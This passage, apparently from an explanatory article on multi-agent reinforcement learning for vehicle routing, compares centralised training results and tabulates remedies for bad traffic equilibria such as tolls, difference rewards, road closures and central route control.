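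The evidence from route choice is mixed. In the URB benchmark, central training beat the human baseline only with QMIX in one small town. At the give-way junction, Psarou and colleagues also tested versions of IPPO and MAPPO with more centralised information. These sometimes learned faster, but only by a few days. From a start at the good equilibrium, both ended with an average trip of 75.2 seconds, against an optimum of 53.1. The vehicles averaged 64.7 seconds and the human drivers 83.9. (The paper also reports 39.5 seconds for centralised IPPO from the bad equilibrium, which cannot be comparable because it is well below the optimum.)

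Central training does not change a selfish vehicle's incentives. If each agent's reward is still its own travel time, every agent on the Braess network will learn to cross, even with a perfect critic. If the reward is the group's travel time, owners have the same incentive to install a selfish policy as they do with difference rewards. Targets can also move again after training, when human drivers or other companies' vehicles respond to the new traffic.

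An operator could go further and let a central controller choose the route for every trip. Separate learners would then not have to coordinate, but *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists heavy communication and computing demands among the drawbacks of central control, along with the risk that one failure stops the whole system. The controller would also need to know where everyone is going.

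### Choosing a remedy

For vehicles with separate owners, closing a link is better if it does harm across most levels of demand, and tolls are better if the harm varies or no closure helps. A single fleet owner can use a shared objective or difference rewards. Central training makes most sense when the equilibrium is good but independent learners fail to reach it.

| Remedy | What the operator must know | Who must agree | Cause of loss it addresses |
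|---|---|---|---|
| Money tolls | Delay on each road, and how drivers weigh money against time | The road authority | Bad equilibrium |
| Difference or marginal-cost rewards | How much delay each agent causes, from a formula or simulation | Every vehicle owner | Bad equilibrium; sometimes failure to find a good one |
| Rewards that agents learn to share | The agents' rewards | Every vehicle owner | Bad equilibrium |
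| Steering signals | Every learner's estimates, the cost curves and the best split | Owners who reveal the estimates and let vehicles use the signals | Failure to coordinate; bad equilibrium only while learners stay mistaken |
| Averaged or partial traffic reports | How strongly drivers react to reports | Whoever publishes the reports | Overreaction to shared information |
| Closing a road to everyone | Delay curves and demand at different times | The road authority | Bad equilibrium, if a harmful link exists |
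| Alternating access | The best split between roads | An authority able to enforce it | Bad equilibrium, including some that no closure can improve |
| Shared objective | The group's total travel time | Every vehicle owner | Bad equilibrium, if agents can detect their own effect |
| Central training, separate action | All agents' observations and choices during training | Every owner whose vehicles train together | Moving targets and unclear credit |
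| Central control of routes | Every trip's origin, destination and departure time | Everyone whose route the controller chooses | Bad incentives and poor coordination within the controlled fleet |
| Smaller learning steps, better-timed exploration or training in phases | The learners' settings and how noisy their rewards are | Whoever trains the vehicles | Failure to reach or keep a good equilibrium; may increase the loss if the equilibrium is bad |
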